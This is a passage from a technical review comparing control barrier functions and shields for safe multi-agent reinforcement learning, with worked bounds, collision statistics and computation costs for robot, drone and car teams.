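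The paper proves a chain of bounds from the distillation loss to the barrier. Let $y$ be the filter's answer in a given state and $\pi$ the team's unfiltered action. The residual $\nu$ measures by how much $\pi$ violates a barrier constraint. It is at most the distance between $\pi$ and $y$, multiplied by 1 for obstacles and $\sqrt2$ for pairs of robots, provided that $y$ itself satisfies the constraint. For robots that control their velocity, the barrier then obeys

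$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_t)-\Delta t\,\nu(x_t).$$

If $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$, the barrier $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, however long the robots run, because the factor $1-\alpha\Delta t$ shrinks old errors at every step. The barriers include a margin $\rho$, so robots touch only if $h<-\rho$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 3 per second and $\rho$ was 0.2 metres between robots, so no two robots can touch while $\nu$ stays below 0.6 m/s. For obstacles, the margin was 0.075 metres, so the limit is 0.225 m/s.

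A robot with local observations cannot reproduce the centralised filter's output exactly, because that output depends on its neighbour's intended action. An exact match is unnecessary, because the two halves of a pair constraint together stay within the limit if each robot violates its own half by less than 0.3 m/s.

### How much the bound guarantees

Training minimises the average loss over sampled states, but the barrier bound depends on the states that the robots actually meet. Gadipudi and colleagues connect the two with a coverage assumption: the deployed team visits no group of states more than $C$ times as often as the training program samples it. The probability of a collision on one constraint at one step is then at most

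$$\frac{C\,E[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2},$$

where $E[\nu^2]$ is the average squared residual over the sampled states.

In the paper's measurements, a velocity-controlled team of five had a root-mean-square residual of 0.05 m/s, and $C$ was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls. The formula then gives a bound of about 4% per step for an obstacle. These bounds add up, so after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, the total exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The team actually collided in 0.7% of episodes. The theorem explains why a lower loss should make the robots safer, but it does not give a collision probability that an operator could rely on. Across 21 policies, a lower loss did go with greater safety, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

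For robots that control their acceleration, the proof needs an extra term for the length of the time step. In an unfavourable simulated approach, the effect of the time step used up 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre margin. The researchers therefore rely on measured collision rates for these robots, which include the drones in the hardware tests.

### Results without a filter

The distilled policies with local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which covered both kinds of dynamics, teams of one or three robots, and two or four obstacles. If the episodes were independent and equally likely to end in a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is 0.17%. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7–8% of episodes in the hardest setting. They cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, while the policies with local observations waited.

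The paper also reports that its baseline CBF-RL, a single-agent method the researchers adapted to teams themselves, collided in up to 44% of episodes with local observations. In the hardest setting, CBF-RL brought at most 13% of the robots to their goals even with the filter on, so its failure there has more to do with poor training than with removing the filter.

A test of the individual components shows where the safety comes from. All the policies in the table controlled acceleration, trained in teams of three and ran without a filter:

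| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Robots reaching their goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions in the small team, but only distillation made the larger team reasonably safe. Distillation by itself was the safest method with 16 robots. Adding reinforcement learning brought more robots to their goals but caused more collisions, and the designer can shift this balance by changing the weight on distillation. With 16 robots, doubling the weight reduced collisions from 7.0% to 1.3%, while cutting it to a fifth raised them to 36%. With three robots,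 neither change caused any collisions, so tests on the original team would not have revealed the difference.

Collisions also increased with team size. The policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starting points and goals, they collided in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to 16 robots and in 3.3% with 20. When all robots had to cross the centre of a circle at once, collisions began with more than twelve robots. Velocity-controlled policies with the same training loss did worse, colliding in 0.7% of episodes with 5 robots and 16.3% with 16. The larger team met crowded situations that the training program had not sampled, a case the coverage assumption excludes.

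In the hardware test, Gadipudi and colleagues flew three or five small Crazyflie drones at a fixed height among stacks of buckets. A motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, and a laptop ran each drone's policy. In most flights, each policy used only information from within its drone's sensing radius. Every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights, including both flights with five drones. In the remaining flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. They had followed their commands accurately, but the policy had steered them together, which is the kind of error a run-time filter is meant to correct.

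## What each method guarantees and what it assumes

A barrier filter and a shield prove safety by the same induction. Each has a set $W$ of states and, for every state $x$ in it, a set $A(x)$ of permitted actions. No state in $W$ breaks the rule, and

$$x_0\in W,\qquad A(x)\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every }x\in W,\qquad \text{every }a\in A(x)\text{ keeps the system in }W.$$

Under these conditions the agent never breaks the rule, whatever action the learned policy proposes. For a barrier filter, $W$ contains the states with $h(x)\ge0$, and for a shield it is the winning region. The designer of a barrier proposes $h$ and must then prove that $A(x)$ is never empty. The algorithm that builds a shield removes every state where $A(x)$ would be empty, so no separate proof is needed, but the result holds only for the model.

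Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, claim an even closer link for systems that move in steps, namely that a set is forward invariant if and only if it has a discrete barrier function. Their condition lets the margin fall by at most $\alpha(h)$ per step, where $\alpha(r)<r$ for every positive $r$. The induction above proves the "if" half, but the "only if" half is false as stated. Suppose a robot 1 metre from a wall rolls up to it in one step and stops. It never leaves the set of safe positions, yet its margin falls from positive to zero, which the condition forbids. The equivalence holds if $\alpha(r)=r$ is also allowed, which is the discrete condition with $\lambda=1$. A shield uses its winning region in this way, as in the example of the car on the grid.

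### The theorems clause by clause

The table compares the basic theorems and adds the conditions that teams need.

| Clause | Barrier filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Property kept | A constraint on the state, $h(x)\ge0$ | A formula in the safety fragment of LTL |
| Time | Continuous, or only the sampling instants in the discrete version | Discrete steps |
| States and actions | Continuous, with a control-affine model for the QP | Finite, or a finite abstraction |
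| Existence of a safe action | The designer must prove it within the machine's limits | Follows from the computation of the winning region |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | $f$ and $g$ | Every possible response to each action, but not its probability |
| Disturbances | None in the basic theorem, bounded ones in the robust version | Any sequence that the abstraction permits |
| Observation | The full state | The full state of the game, including the automaton |
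| Communication | All states and nominal actions for a central filter, neighbours' states for fixed shares | All states and proposed actions for a central shield, none for local masks that each agent can work out by itself |
| Cooperation | Every agent keeps to its share | Every agent keeps to its mask |
| Starting condition | $h(x_0)\ge0$ | The starting state is in the winning region |

### When an assumption fails

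If an agent starts outside $W$, $h$ is negative and the barrier condition requires it to rise, so the filter still guides the agent back towards $W$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a starting margin of −1 metre, the margin must be at least −0.35 metres after ten steps, provided the machine is strong enough to achieve this. A shield only classifies states as safe or unsafe, so it permits no action outside the winning region. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore tells designers to define a separate fallback, such as braking, landing or permitting only the least risky action.

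Barriers also seem to handle errors in the dynamics better than shields do, since a small persistent error pushes the state only a limited distance out of the safe set. They lose this advantage when the machine has no spare control force. The car on the grid, at a speed of 3 and a gap of 3, is on the edge of its winning region. If its brakes fail for one step, which the model excludes, it reaches a gap of 0 at the same speed and then crashes even under full braking. A car with a stopping-distance barrier has the same problem, because on the edge of its safe set it is already braking as hard as it can. Neither absolute guarantee covers unbounded disturbances, such as normally distributed gusts of wind, so the designer then has to accept some probability of failure.

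Both methods can miss what happens between two steps. Suppose two robots in neighbouring cells of a narrow aisle swap places. They occupy different cells before and after the step, so a rule against sharing a cell permits the swap, although the robots would have to drive through each other. The designer needs a separate rule against swaps. The guarantee for Xu and colleagues' backup-horizon filter likewise covers only the sampling instants.

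If the real machine is not control-affine, the QP uses the wrong constraint and may return an action that breaks the true condition. If an abstraction leaves out a transition, the winning region may contain states from which the agent cannot stay safe. In both cases the filter keeps running without warning.

Both methods have to be more conservative when observations can be wrong. A barrier filter can subtract the largest possible effect of the error from $h$. A shield can permit only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. For example, at a speed of 2, the car on the grid may accelerate at a gap of 6 but not at a gap of 5. If its sensor can be wrong by one cell, the shield has to block acceleration at a reading of 6. The car still has a safe action, because braking is safe in all the possible states. A robot that might have to swerve left in one possible state and right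 in another may have no action that is safe in both.

A lost message does not necessarily break a team's guarantee. The theorem from Xu and colleagues suggests that a car that detects a missing broadcast could switch to its backup manoeuvre and still meet its part of the agreement, because that manoeuvre needs no data about the other cars. An old message that looks current is more dangerous, because it leads the car to calculate the wrong budget. With local masks, an agent that loses track of the shield's state may choose an action from the wrong mask. If a teammate ignores its share or mask, both methods have to treat that teammate as a disturbance, which shrinks the set of safe states or leaves none.

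### The same check with a different correction

The two methods come closest when both rely on a backup manoeuvre. The backup-horizon filter requires $B_e(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)B_e(x_k)$ for every constraint $e$, where $B_e$ is the smallest margin during full braking. With $\lambda=1$, this becomes

$$B_e(x_{k+1})\ge0.$$

Xu and colleagues point out that model predictive shielding makes the same check as the barrier filter if both use the same model and backup. When an action fails the check, model predictive shielding replaces it with the backup, whereas the barrier filter changes it to the closest action that passes.

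Suppose the car with 5 m/s² brakes drives at 10 m/s and would stop 0.6 metres short of the obstacle if it braked fully now. Its policy proposes to hold this speed for 0.1 seconds, after which the car could no longer stop in time. Model predictive shielding makes it brake at 5 m/s². The barrier filter with $\lambda=1$ makes it brake at 2.0 m/s², but this uses up the whole 0.6-metre margin, so the car has to brake at 5 m/s² in the next step. With $\lambda=0.5$, it brakes at 3.5 m/s² and then, if the policy again proposes to hold its speed, at 4.2 m/s².

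A smaller $\lambda$ therefore spreads a correction over several steps, but safety does not depend on $\lambda$. When Xu and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the cars never collided or left the certified set. Only $\lambda=0.1$ slowed traffic noticeably, reducing the rate at which cars reached their exits from 1.20 to 1.02 per second.

This equivalence does not hold for every shield. Model predictive shielding classifies a state as safe only if one fixed manoeuvre, such as braking, works from there. A shield that solves the whole game also accepts states where braking would fail but swerving would succeed.

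### Why separate permissions exclude coordinated actions

Agents that choose separately can combine their permitted actions in any way. Their permissions $R^1,\dots,R^n$ must therefore satisfy

$$R^1\times\dots\times R^n\ \subseteq\ A(x),$$

where $A(x)$ now contains the safe joint actions. Adalat and colleagues call such a product a local action rectangle. For the two robots that split a limit on their combined speed, it is an actual rectangle. Their safe pairs of forward speeds form a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the equal split keeps a square that covers half of it. No other pair of separate limits covers more. If $n$ agents share one budget in this way, for example robots that draw current from the same supply, the largest rectangle covers a fraction $n!/n^n$ of the safe combinations. This is 22% for three agents and 4% for five.

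The same problem arises with finite actions, as the example with two agents and one unsafe pair showed. Suppose at most one of ten robots may enter a lift at a time. There are 11 safe joint actions, since either no robot enters or one does. Fixed masks can permit only one particular robot to enter, so they allow only 2 of the 11.

These fractions do not measure lost performance, because the team may never need the excluded combinations. Xu and colleagues tested their filters with up to 50 cars on the roundabout. The decentralised filter rejects some safe pairs of actions, but with up to 20 cars, the mean speed stayed within 1% of the mean speed under the centralised filter. With more cars, it was at most 5% lower.

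A team can recover excluded combinations by using adjustable shares or a suitable contract to change the rectangle from state to state. All agents must then know which rectangle applies, and this is difficult if they observe different things. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable for distributed systems, meaning that no single algorithm can settle every case.

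### Constraints on states and rules about sequences

A basic barrier enforces a constraint on the current state. The designer can combine several constraints by taking the minimum of their functions for "and" and the maximum for "or". If a drone must fly either above 10 metres or outside a park, its barrier is the larger of its height minus 10 and its distance from the park. These combined functions have kinks where their gradient does not exist, which causes difficulty in continuous time. The 2019 paper by Ahmadi and colleagues avoids this difficulty because its discrete condition compares only the values of $h$ at successive steps.

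Shields also handle rules about order and memory. A robot might have to stay out of a laboratory until someone has disinfected it. Adalat and colleagues include an operator for such rules, the weak until $\mathbf{W}$, in their safety fragment:

$$\neg\,\text{in laboratory}\ \ \mathbf{W}\ \ \text{disinfected}.$$

The robot must stay outside until someone disinfects it, or forever if nobody does. Like the rule for the tank's valve, this rule needs memory, so a barrier on the robot's position alone cannot express it.

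If the state also records whether the disinfection has taken place, the rule becomes a constraint on the current state. A shield's automaton keeps this record automatically. A barrier designer can add the same variable by hand, but it jumps from "no" to "yes", and the continuous barrier condition covers only smooth changes. Barrier methods for temporal logic must handle such jumps or avoid them.

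### Goals and deadlines

Neither a basic barrier filter nor a basic shield guarantees that agents reach their goals. A barrier filter can leave robots in deadlock. A basic shield enforces only specifications in the safety fragment of temporal logic, and a requirement to reach a goal belongs to that fragment only if it has a deadline.

Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses deadlines in real time. For example, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(\text{distance}\le1)$ requires a robot to come within 1 metre of its goal during the next 10 seconds. A time-varying barrier can enforce this. If the robot starts 8 metres away, let

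$$b(x,t)=10-0.9\,t-\text{distance}.$$

The robot starts with $b=2$. The set where $b\ge0$ is a disc around the goal that shrinks from a radius of 10 metres to 1 metre, so a robot that stays inside it meets the deadline. The barrier condition gains a term for the passing of time:

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial t}+L_f b+L_g b\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(b).$$

For a robot that controls its velocity and drives towards the goal at speed $v$, this becomes $-0.9+v\ge-\alpha(b)$. On the edge of the disc, the robot must move at at least 0.9 m/s. If its top speed is lower, the barrier is not valid. If another robot blocks the way, the deadline may require a speed that the collision barrier does not allow, and the QP then has no solution.

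In *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2020) develop a decentralised controller from time-varying barriers. The usual invariance theorem does not cover this controller because it is discontinuous, so they prove its guarantee with nonsmooth analysis, which extends calculus to functions with kinks and jumps. They also test the controller in simulations.

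Tasks that contain "or" are hard to handle with this approach. If a robot may go to either of two stations, the maximum of the two barriers has a V-shaped valley halfway between the stations, where its gradient switches from pointing toward one station to pointing toward the other. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (2022) addresses this case, and *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) aims to cover all STL tasks.

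A shield can also enforce a deadline, using an automaton that counts the remaining steps. A robot that is 7 cells from its goal and has 10 steps left may wait for up to 3 steps before the shield makes it move. But if the model allows another agent to block the robot indefinitely, the starting state is outside the winning region, so no shield exists.

### Switching barriers with an automaton

A designer can use an automaton to select the barriers instead of putting a whole task into one moving barrier. Each automaton state has one barrier for what the robot must avoid and another for where it must go next.

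The second kind of barrier has to bring the robot into a set within a known time. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, give a discrete condition for this:

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ \rho\,h(x_k)+\varepsilon(1-\rho),\qquad 0<\rho<1,\quad \varepsilon>0.$$

The margin approaches $\varepsilon$ or a higher value, so it becomes positive after a finite number of steps. Suppose a robot is 4 metres outside its target area, with $\rho=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=1$ metre. It must cover at least 1 metre in the first step and arrive by the eighth. The proof assumes the robot always has an action that makes the required progress, so it does not apply to a robot in deadlock. *Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Finite Time Control Barrier Certificates and Temporal Logic*, cited in *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots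 under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2021), uses continuous-time conditions of this type.

The robot must already satisfy the new barrier at the moment of the switch, so proving each barrier valid separately is not enough. Suppose a robot may drive at 2 m/s when empty and at 1 m/s when loaded. If it collects its load while moving at 1.5 m/s, it immediately breaks the new limit. The designer has to make the first barrier slow the robot down near the pick-up point. The fixed-point computation for a shield derives such requirements automatically, because it works backwards through the automaton and the environment together.

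### Barriers on what the team believes

The 2019 paper by Ahmadi and colleagues applies barriers to teams that cannot observe the full state. It uses a multi-agent partially observable Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and gives the probability of each transition and each sensor reading. The agents share all their readings without noise or delay, and use them to calculate a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every state. After joint action $a$ and reading $z$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$ to

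$$b'(q')=\frac{O(q',a,z)\sum_q T(q,a,q')\,b(q)}{\sum_{q'}O(q',a,z)\sum_q T(q,a,q')\,b(q)},$$

where $T$ contains the transition probabilities and $O$ the probabilities of the readings.

The belief varies continuously even though the states are finite, so a barrier can limit it directly. For example, $h(b)=0.05-P(\text{collision})$ keeps the believed probability of a collision at or below 5%. At each step, the algorithm calculates the next belief for every joint action, rejects the actions that violate the barrier condition and picks the remaining one with the highest expected reward. When it filters an existing policy, it instead picks the permitted action whose expected reward is closest to that of the policy's action. This keeps the reward close to the original, but the behaviour may change because quite different actions can earn similar rewards.

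The invariance theorem applies to a belief that already evolves by a fixed rule, and it does not show that the search will find a permitted joint action at every step. The next belief also depends on a sensor reading that the team does not have yet. Suppose the safe set limits the believed risk to 5%, and the team believes there is a 4% chance that a person is behind a shelf. Its sensor raises an alarm 90% of the time if someone is there and 10% of the time if nobody is. After an alarm, the probability rises to 27%, so the belief leaves the safe set even though no robot did anything dangerous. For an absolute guarantee, the joint action would have to satisfy the condition for every possible reading. Even that would limit only the believed risk at each moment, and the risk over a whole run could be much higher.

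The 2020 paper adds a temporal logic for beliefs. It turns "always" into an ordinary barrier, "eventually" into the finite-time condition above, "and" into a minimum, and "or" into a maximum. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid automata because translating a formula into one can add arbitrarily many states. They call the result a "safety-shield", although it does not solve a game and so has no winning region. Their translation of "the state is in $A$" uses $h(b)=P(A)-1$, which is nonnegative only when the team is certain that the state is in $A$. With noisy sensors, it would be better to use the logic's belief conditions, such as $P(A)\ge0.95$.

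### Guarantees from a learned model

All these methods need some knowledge of the dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces this requirement for a single agent by learning a model of the dynamics during training. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows where data are scarce.

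Model predictive shielding with an uncertain model also needs a backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller is already known to be safe. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took the action and the backup controller then ran for $N$ steps. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that represents the uncertainty. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

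Each check can fail with probability up to $\varepsilon_t$, and these probabilities add up over a run. With $\varepsilon_t=10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the proof gives a safety probability of at least 90%. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model and prediction errors that are close to normally distributed. The ellipsoids also appear too small for the stated tolerance, because their size is calculated from the normal distribution for one variable. With $\varepsilon_t=10^{-5}$ and four state variables, such an ellipsoid contains the state with a probability of about 99.89% instead of the intended 99.999%. A state outside the ellipsoid may still be safe, but the stated bound does not follow from this calculation.

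In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents had no safety violations at the end of training. They had some early in training because the model was not yet calibrated, so the guarantee did not hold when exploration is most dangerous. On one obstacle task, an unshielded method that adjusts a penalty for violations had a higher average return (34.2 compared with 22.9) but was unsafe in every run.

The method also requires more knowledge of the dynamics than its description suggests, because someone has to verify the backup controller and its invariant set before learning starts. For a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's dynamics. The shield then intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for survival, but the learned policy never controlled it. In a team, a model calibrated on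 teammates' old behaviour could also become wrong as they learn.

### A barrier used as a heuristic

*Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026) uses the idea of a barrier but not the theorem behind it. Four agents move around a network of 50 to 200 nodes and monitor some of the nodes as targets. The uncertainty about a target grows by 1 in each step when no agent is there and falls by 1 in each step when one is. The agents do not communicate. Each remembers what it has seen and uses a neural network to predict the uncertainty elsewhere.

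The paper describes safety as keeping every target's uncertainty below a threshold and defines a margin $h$ accordingly. But the threshold is 500, the number of steps in a run, and the simulation caps uncertainty at 100, so the true margin can never become negative. The filter removes every move to a node whose predicted uncertainty is less than 90% of the highest prediction in the network, without comparing margins from one step to the next. If no moves remain, the agent goes to the reachable node with the highest predicted uncertainty, regardless of the learned policy.

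This is an action mask based on estimates, and it does not provably keep the system in a safe set. Rogalski and Welikala call it a heuristic. It lowered average uncertainty from 3,006 to 1,736. Agents that moved at random also averaged 3,006, and a centralised learned policy averaged 2,357. The mask was less successful at its stated purpose of preventing neglect. The longest time that a target went without a visit averaged 1,177 steps, compared with 322 under the centralised policy.

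## What each method costs to compute

Most of the computation for a shield happens before deployment. A barrier filter needs almost no preparation if the designer just writes down a function $h$, but it must solve a quadratic program at every control step. Proving that $h$ is valid can take as much computation as building a shield, and many designers skip the proof. Xu and colleagues note that no general method yields a valid barrier for machines with limited controls.

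### Counting states and counting constraints

Suppose each robot has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, and a grid divides each variable into ten cells. A team of $n$ robots then has $10^{4n}$ joint grid states, but only $n(n-1)/2$ pair constraints:

| Robots | State variables | Joint grid states | Pair constraints in the QP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $10^4$ | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | $10^8$ | 1 |
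| 3 | 12 | $10^{12}$ | 3 |
| 20 | 80 | $10^{80}$ | 190 |

If each robot has five actions, a table with one bit for each pair of state and action takes about 6 kilobytes for one robot. Three robots have 125 joint actions, and their table takes about 16 terabytes. Halving the cell width would multiply their number of states by $2^{12}=4{,}096$. Current shields can handle billions of states, which is enough for two of these robots but not for three.

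The table understates how much computation barriers need. There are only 190 constraints because the filter considers the robots two at a time, and a designer could do the same with shields. One shield for a pair of identical robots has $10^8$ states and would serve all 190 pairs. But like pair barriers, these pair shields could conflict when a robot is caught between two others. To prove that the constraints never conflict, the designer has to reason about all 80 variables together, unless there is a shortcut, such as a braking manoeuvre that satisfies every constraint at once.

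### Compiling the rule and solving the game

Computing a shield starts with turning the LTL formula into an automaton. The usual translation first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for the same event. Its states record which parts of the formula still have to come true, so a formula with $n$ parts can require $2^n$ states. The safety game needs a deterministic automaton, with exactly one next state per event. Each of its states stands for a set of nondeterministic ones, so it can have up to $2^{2^n}$ states. For $n=5$, the bounds are 32 and about 4.3 billion states.

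*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) gives an algorithm that builds a controller for any LTL formula that a controller can satisfy. Its running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and later research showed that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Restricting formulas to the safety fragment makes the synthesis game easier to solve, but the worst-case running time is still doubly exponential.

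Writing the rule in terms of past events avoids the second exponential. For example, the current truth of "the valve has been closed for the last two seconds" depends only on the latest event and on which parts of the formula held one step earlier. One bit per part is enough to record which parts held, so a deterministic automaton needs at most $2^n$ states. In practice, safety rules are often so short that the bound hardly matters. The automaton for the water tank's valve has seven states, and a rule that only forbids collisions needs two.

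The algorithm then combines the automaton with the environment model, which multiplies their numbers of states. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues, in which agents rely on one another's obligations, require one automaton per agent. Three agents with seven-state automata can therefore make the game $7^3=343$ times as large as the environment model. The number of contracts to check also grows with the number of agents. With 64 candidate obligations per agent, there are 4,096 possible contracts for two agents and more than a billion for five.

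Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of its graph, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For each state, the algorithm counts the actions that still look safe. When it marks a state as dangerous, it follows the transitions into that state backwards, blocks every action that could lead there and lowers the counts. A state whose count reaches zero is marked as dangerous too. The algorithm processes each transition at most once. For a probabilistic shield with a finite horizon, the time also grows linearly with the length of the horizon. But the graph grows exponentially with the number of agents, so linear time is still too long for a large team.

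At run time, a precomputed shield only has to update its automaton and look up the permitted actions, while an online shield has to search at every step. With a horizon of three steps, there are 27 action sequences for one car on the grid, 19,683 for three cars and more than $10^{14}$ for ten.

### When no algorithm can find local controllers

Computing local controllers directly is even harder when agents observe different things. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every LTL formula and every division of information among the agents, whether suitable local controllers exist. The problem is undecidable even with two agents if each receives inputs that the other cannot see. An agent may have to remember an arbitrarily long history to work out what the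 other could have observed, so the algorithm would have to consider controllers of unbounded size.

The problem becomes decidable if the agents' information is ordered, so that each agent knows everything the next one knows. Even then, the cost of the general algorithm grows as a tower of exponentials. Multi-agent shields use simpler restrictions:

- ElSayed-Aly and colleagues let every agent observe the joint state, so the shields can solve ordinary games with full information.
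- Brorholt and colleagues consider only shields without memory, whose masks depend on the current observation. There are finitely many of these, but far too many to try. An agent with three actions has seven nonempty masks per observation, so 100 observations allow $7^{100}$ shields, or about $10^{84}$. The designer avoids this search by supplying the local guarantees.
- Adalat and colleagues limit the length of the local obligations, which leaves a finite list of contracts.

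Under the last two restrictions, a failed search does not prove that the agents cannot be safe, because a shield with memory or a longer obligation might still work.

### Measured synthesis times

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed each of their shields within two minutes on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. Each of their factored shields for the grid maps covers a block of 3 × 3 cells, so an agent can be in one of the nine cells or "outside", which makes ten possible positions. Two agents have 100 combinations of positions, however large the map is. But each agent also has two extra actions, for joining and leaving a shield.

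The four-agent tasks use blocks of 5 × 5 cells. A single shield covering all four agents would have to distinguish $26^4$, or about 457,000, combinations of positions. This is why a factored shield limits the number of agents it admits.

Brorholt and colleagues measured the difference between centralised and local shields on their car platoon:

| Platoon | Largest permitted gap | Centralised shield | Local shields |
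|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cars, 2 of them controlled | 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 3 cars, 2 of them controlled | 200 m | Under 3% complete after 12 hours | 6.5 seconds |
| 10 cars, 9 of them controlled | 200 m | Not attempted | 6.5 seconds |

The time to compute local shields does not depend on the number of cars. All the controlled cars have the same dynamics and the same rule, so the algorithm computes one shield and every car uses a copy. A platoon with different types of vehicles would need a separate computation for each type.

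The number of states explains much of the difference between the centralised shield's 78 minutes and the local shield's 3 seconds. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s in steps of 2 m/s, which gives 16 values. If the grid divides distance into whole metres, a local shield for gaps of up to 50 metres has about $16^2\times50=12{,}800$ states. The centralised shield covers three speeds and two gaps, which gives about 10 million states. That is 800 times as many states and, because two cars choose at once, 2,400 times as many state-action pairs. The centralised shield took 1,560 times as long to compute.

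With gaps of up to 200 metres, a local shield has about 51,000 states and a centralised one about 160 million. The centralised shield has only 16 times as many states as the one computed in 78 minutes, so the number of states alone does not explain why its computation had made so little progress after 12 hours. For ten cars, the joint grid would have more than $10^{32}$ states.

### The cost of proving a barrier valid

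How expensive it is to prove a barrier valid depends on how the designer obtains it. A sum-of-squares search for a polynomial barrier has to fill in a symmetric matrix. The matrix has one row for each product of state variables up to half the polynomial's degree. For a polynomial of degree four in $k$ variables, this is $(k+1)(k+2)/2$ rows:

| Robots | State variables | Rows, degree 4 | Rows, degree 6 |
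|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 12 | 91 | 455 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,321 | 91,881 |

For twenty robots and degree four, the matrix has 5.5 million independent entries, far fewer than the $10^{80}$ grid states. For a fixed degree, the number of entries grows polynomially with the number of robots. But a low-degree polynomial may be unable to describe a useful safe set, and the matrix grows quickly as the degree increases.

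Verifying a neural barrier can also take exponentially long. Even checking a linear bound on the output of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest safe set, so its filter restricts the agents least. Xu and colleagues rule it out for large teams because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their car model has five variables (two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle). With ten cells per variable, two cars have $10^{10}$ grid states, and the 16 cars in their roundabout experiments have $10^{80}$. The same growth limits shields, because both methods work through a grid of the joint state.

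A proof on paper can avoid all of this computation. The theorem for the backup-horizon filter covers any number of cars, but each car still has to calculate the braking predictions at every control step.

If a robot's brakes wear down, the designer of a stopping-distance barrier can enter a lower braking limit into the formula, and the same proof applies. But a shield computed for the old limit is no longer reliable, so the algorithm has to solve the game again, which is a minor inconvenience if it takes 6.5 seconds but not if it takes 78 minutes.

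### The cost of a barrier filter at each step

The joint QP grows much more slowly than a grid. Gadipudi and colleagues use one constraint for each pair of robots, one for each robot and obstacle, and one for each robot and wall. With $m$ obstacles and four walls, this gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}+n(m+4)$$

constraints, not counting limits on speed and acceleration. In their test with two obstacles, three robots have 21 constraints and twenty have 310.

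The median time to solve this QP on one CPU thread rose from 0.3 ms for three simulated robots to 16.9 ms for twenty. The robots controlled their own acceleration and received a new command every 50 ms. The solve time grew 56-fold although the number of constraints grew only 15-fold, because the solver also had more unknowns. Each robot has two acceleration components, so there were 6 unknowns for three robots and 40 for twenty.

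The policy trained to imitate the filter took 0.6 ms per robot for every team size, so the QP is faster for three robots. A single computer running twenty policies one after another would need 12 ms, not much less than the QP's 16.9 ms. Evaluating several at once could be faster. In the drone flights, a laptop did this for all five drones in 0.60 ms. The larger advantage is that each robot can run its own policy without waiting for the others' states and proposed actions. The 16.9 ms does not include the time to collect these.

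A filter can also slow down training. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of an action by sampling what the policy would do next, and the filter would have to correct each of these sampled actions too. With the settings of Gadipudi and colleagues, this would take 8,192 QPs per simulation step, or about 3 seconds at 0.4 ms each. They use implicit Q-learning, which avoids these QPs. Distillation still requires 512 per step, which would take about 0.2 seconds at the same speed.

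### How a decentralised filter stays fast

Xu and colleagues timed their filters on an Apple M2 Max, with simulated traffic on the roundabout and a control period of 100 ms. With 2 to 50 vehicles, the decentralised backup-horizon filter took 3.3 to 8.0 ms per step on average. The centralised version took longer than the control period with 20 or more vehicles, so its commands would arrive too late, even though the time to solve a QP does not grow exponentially.

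The decentralised filter is fast because each car considers only those it could reach before both have stopped. Let $v$ be a car's speed, $\Delta t$ the control period, and $\hat v$ the speed after one step of full acceleration. With maximum braking $b$, the car can travel at most

$$D=v\,\Delta t+2\hat v\,\Delta t+\frac{\hat v^2}{2b}.$$

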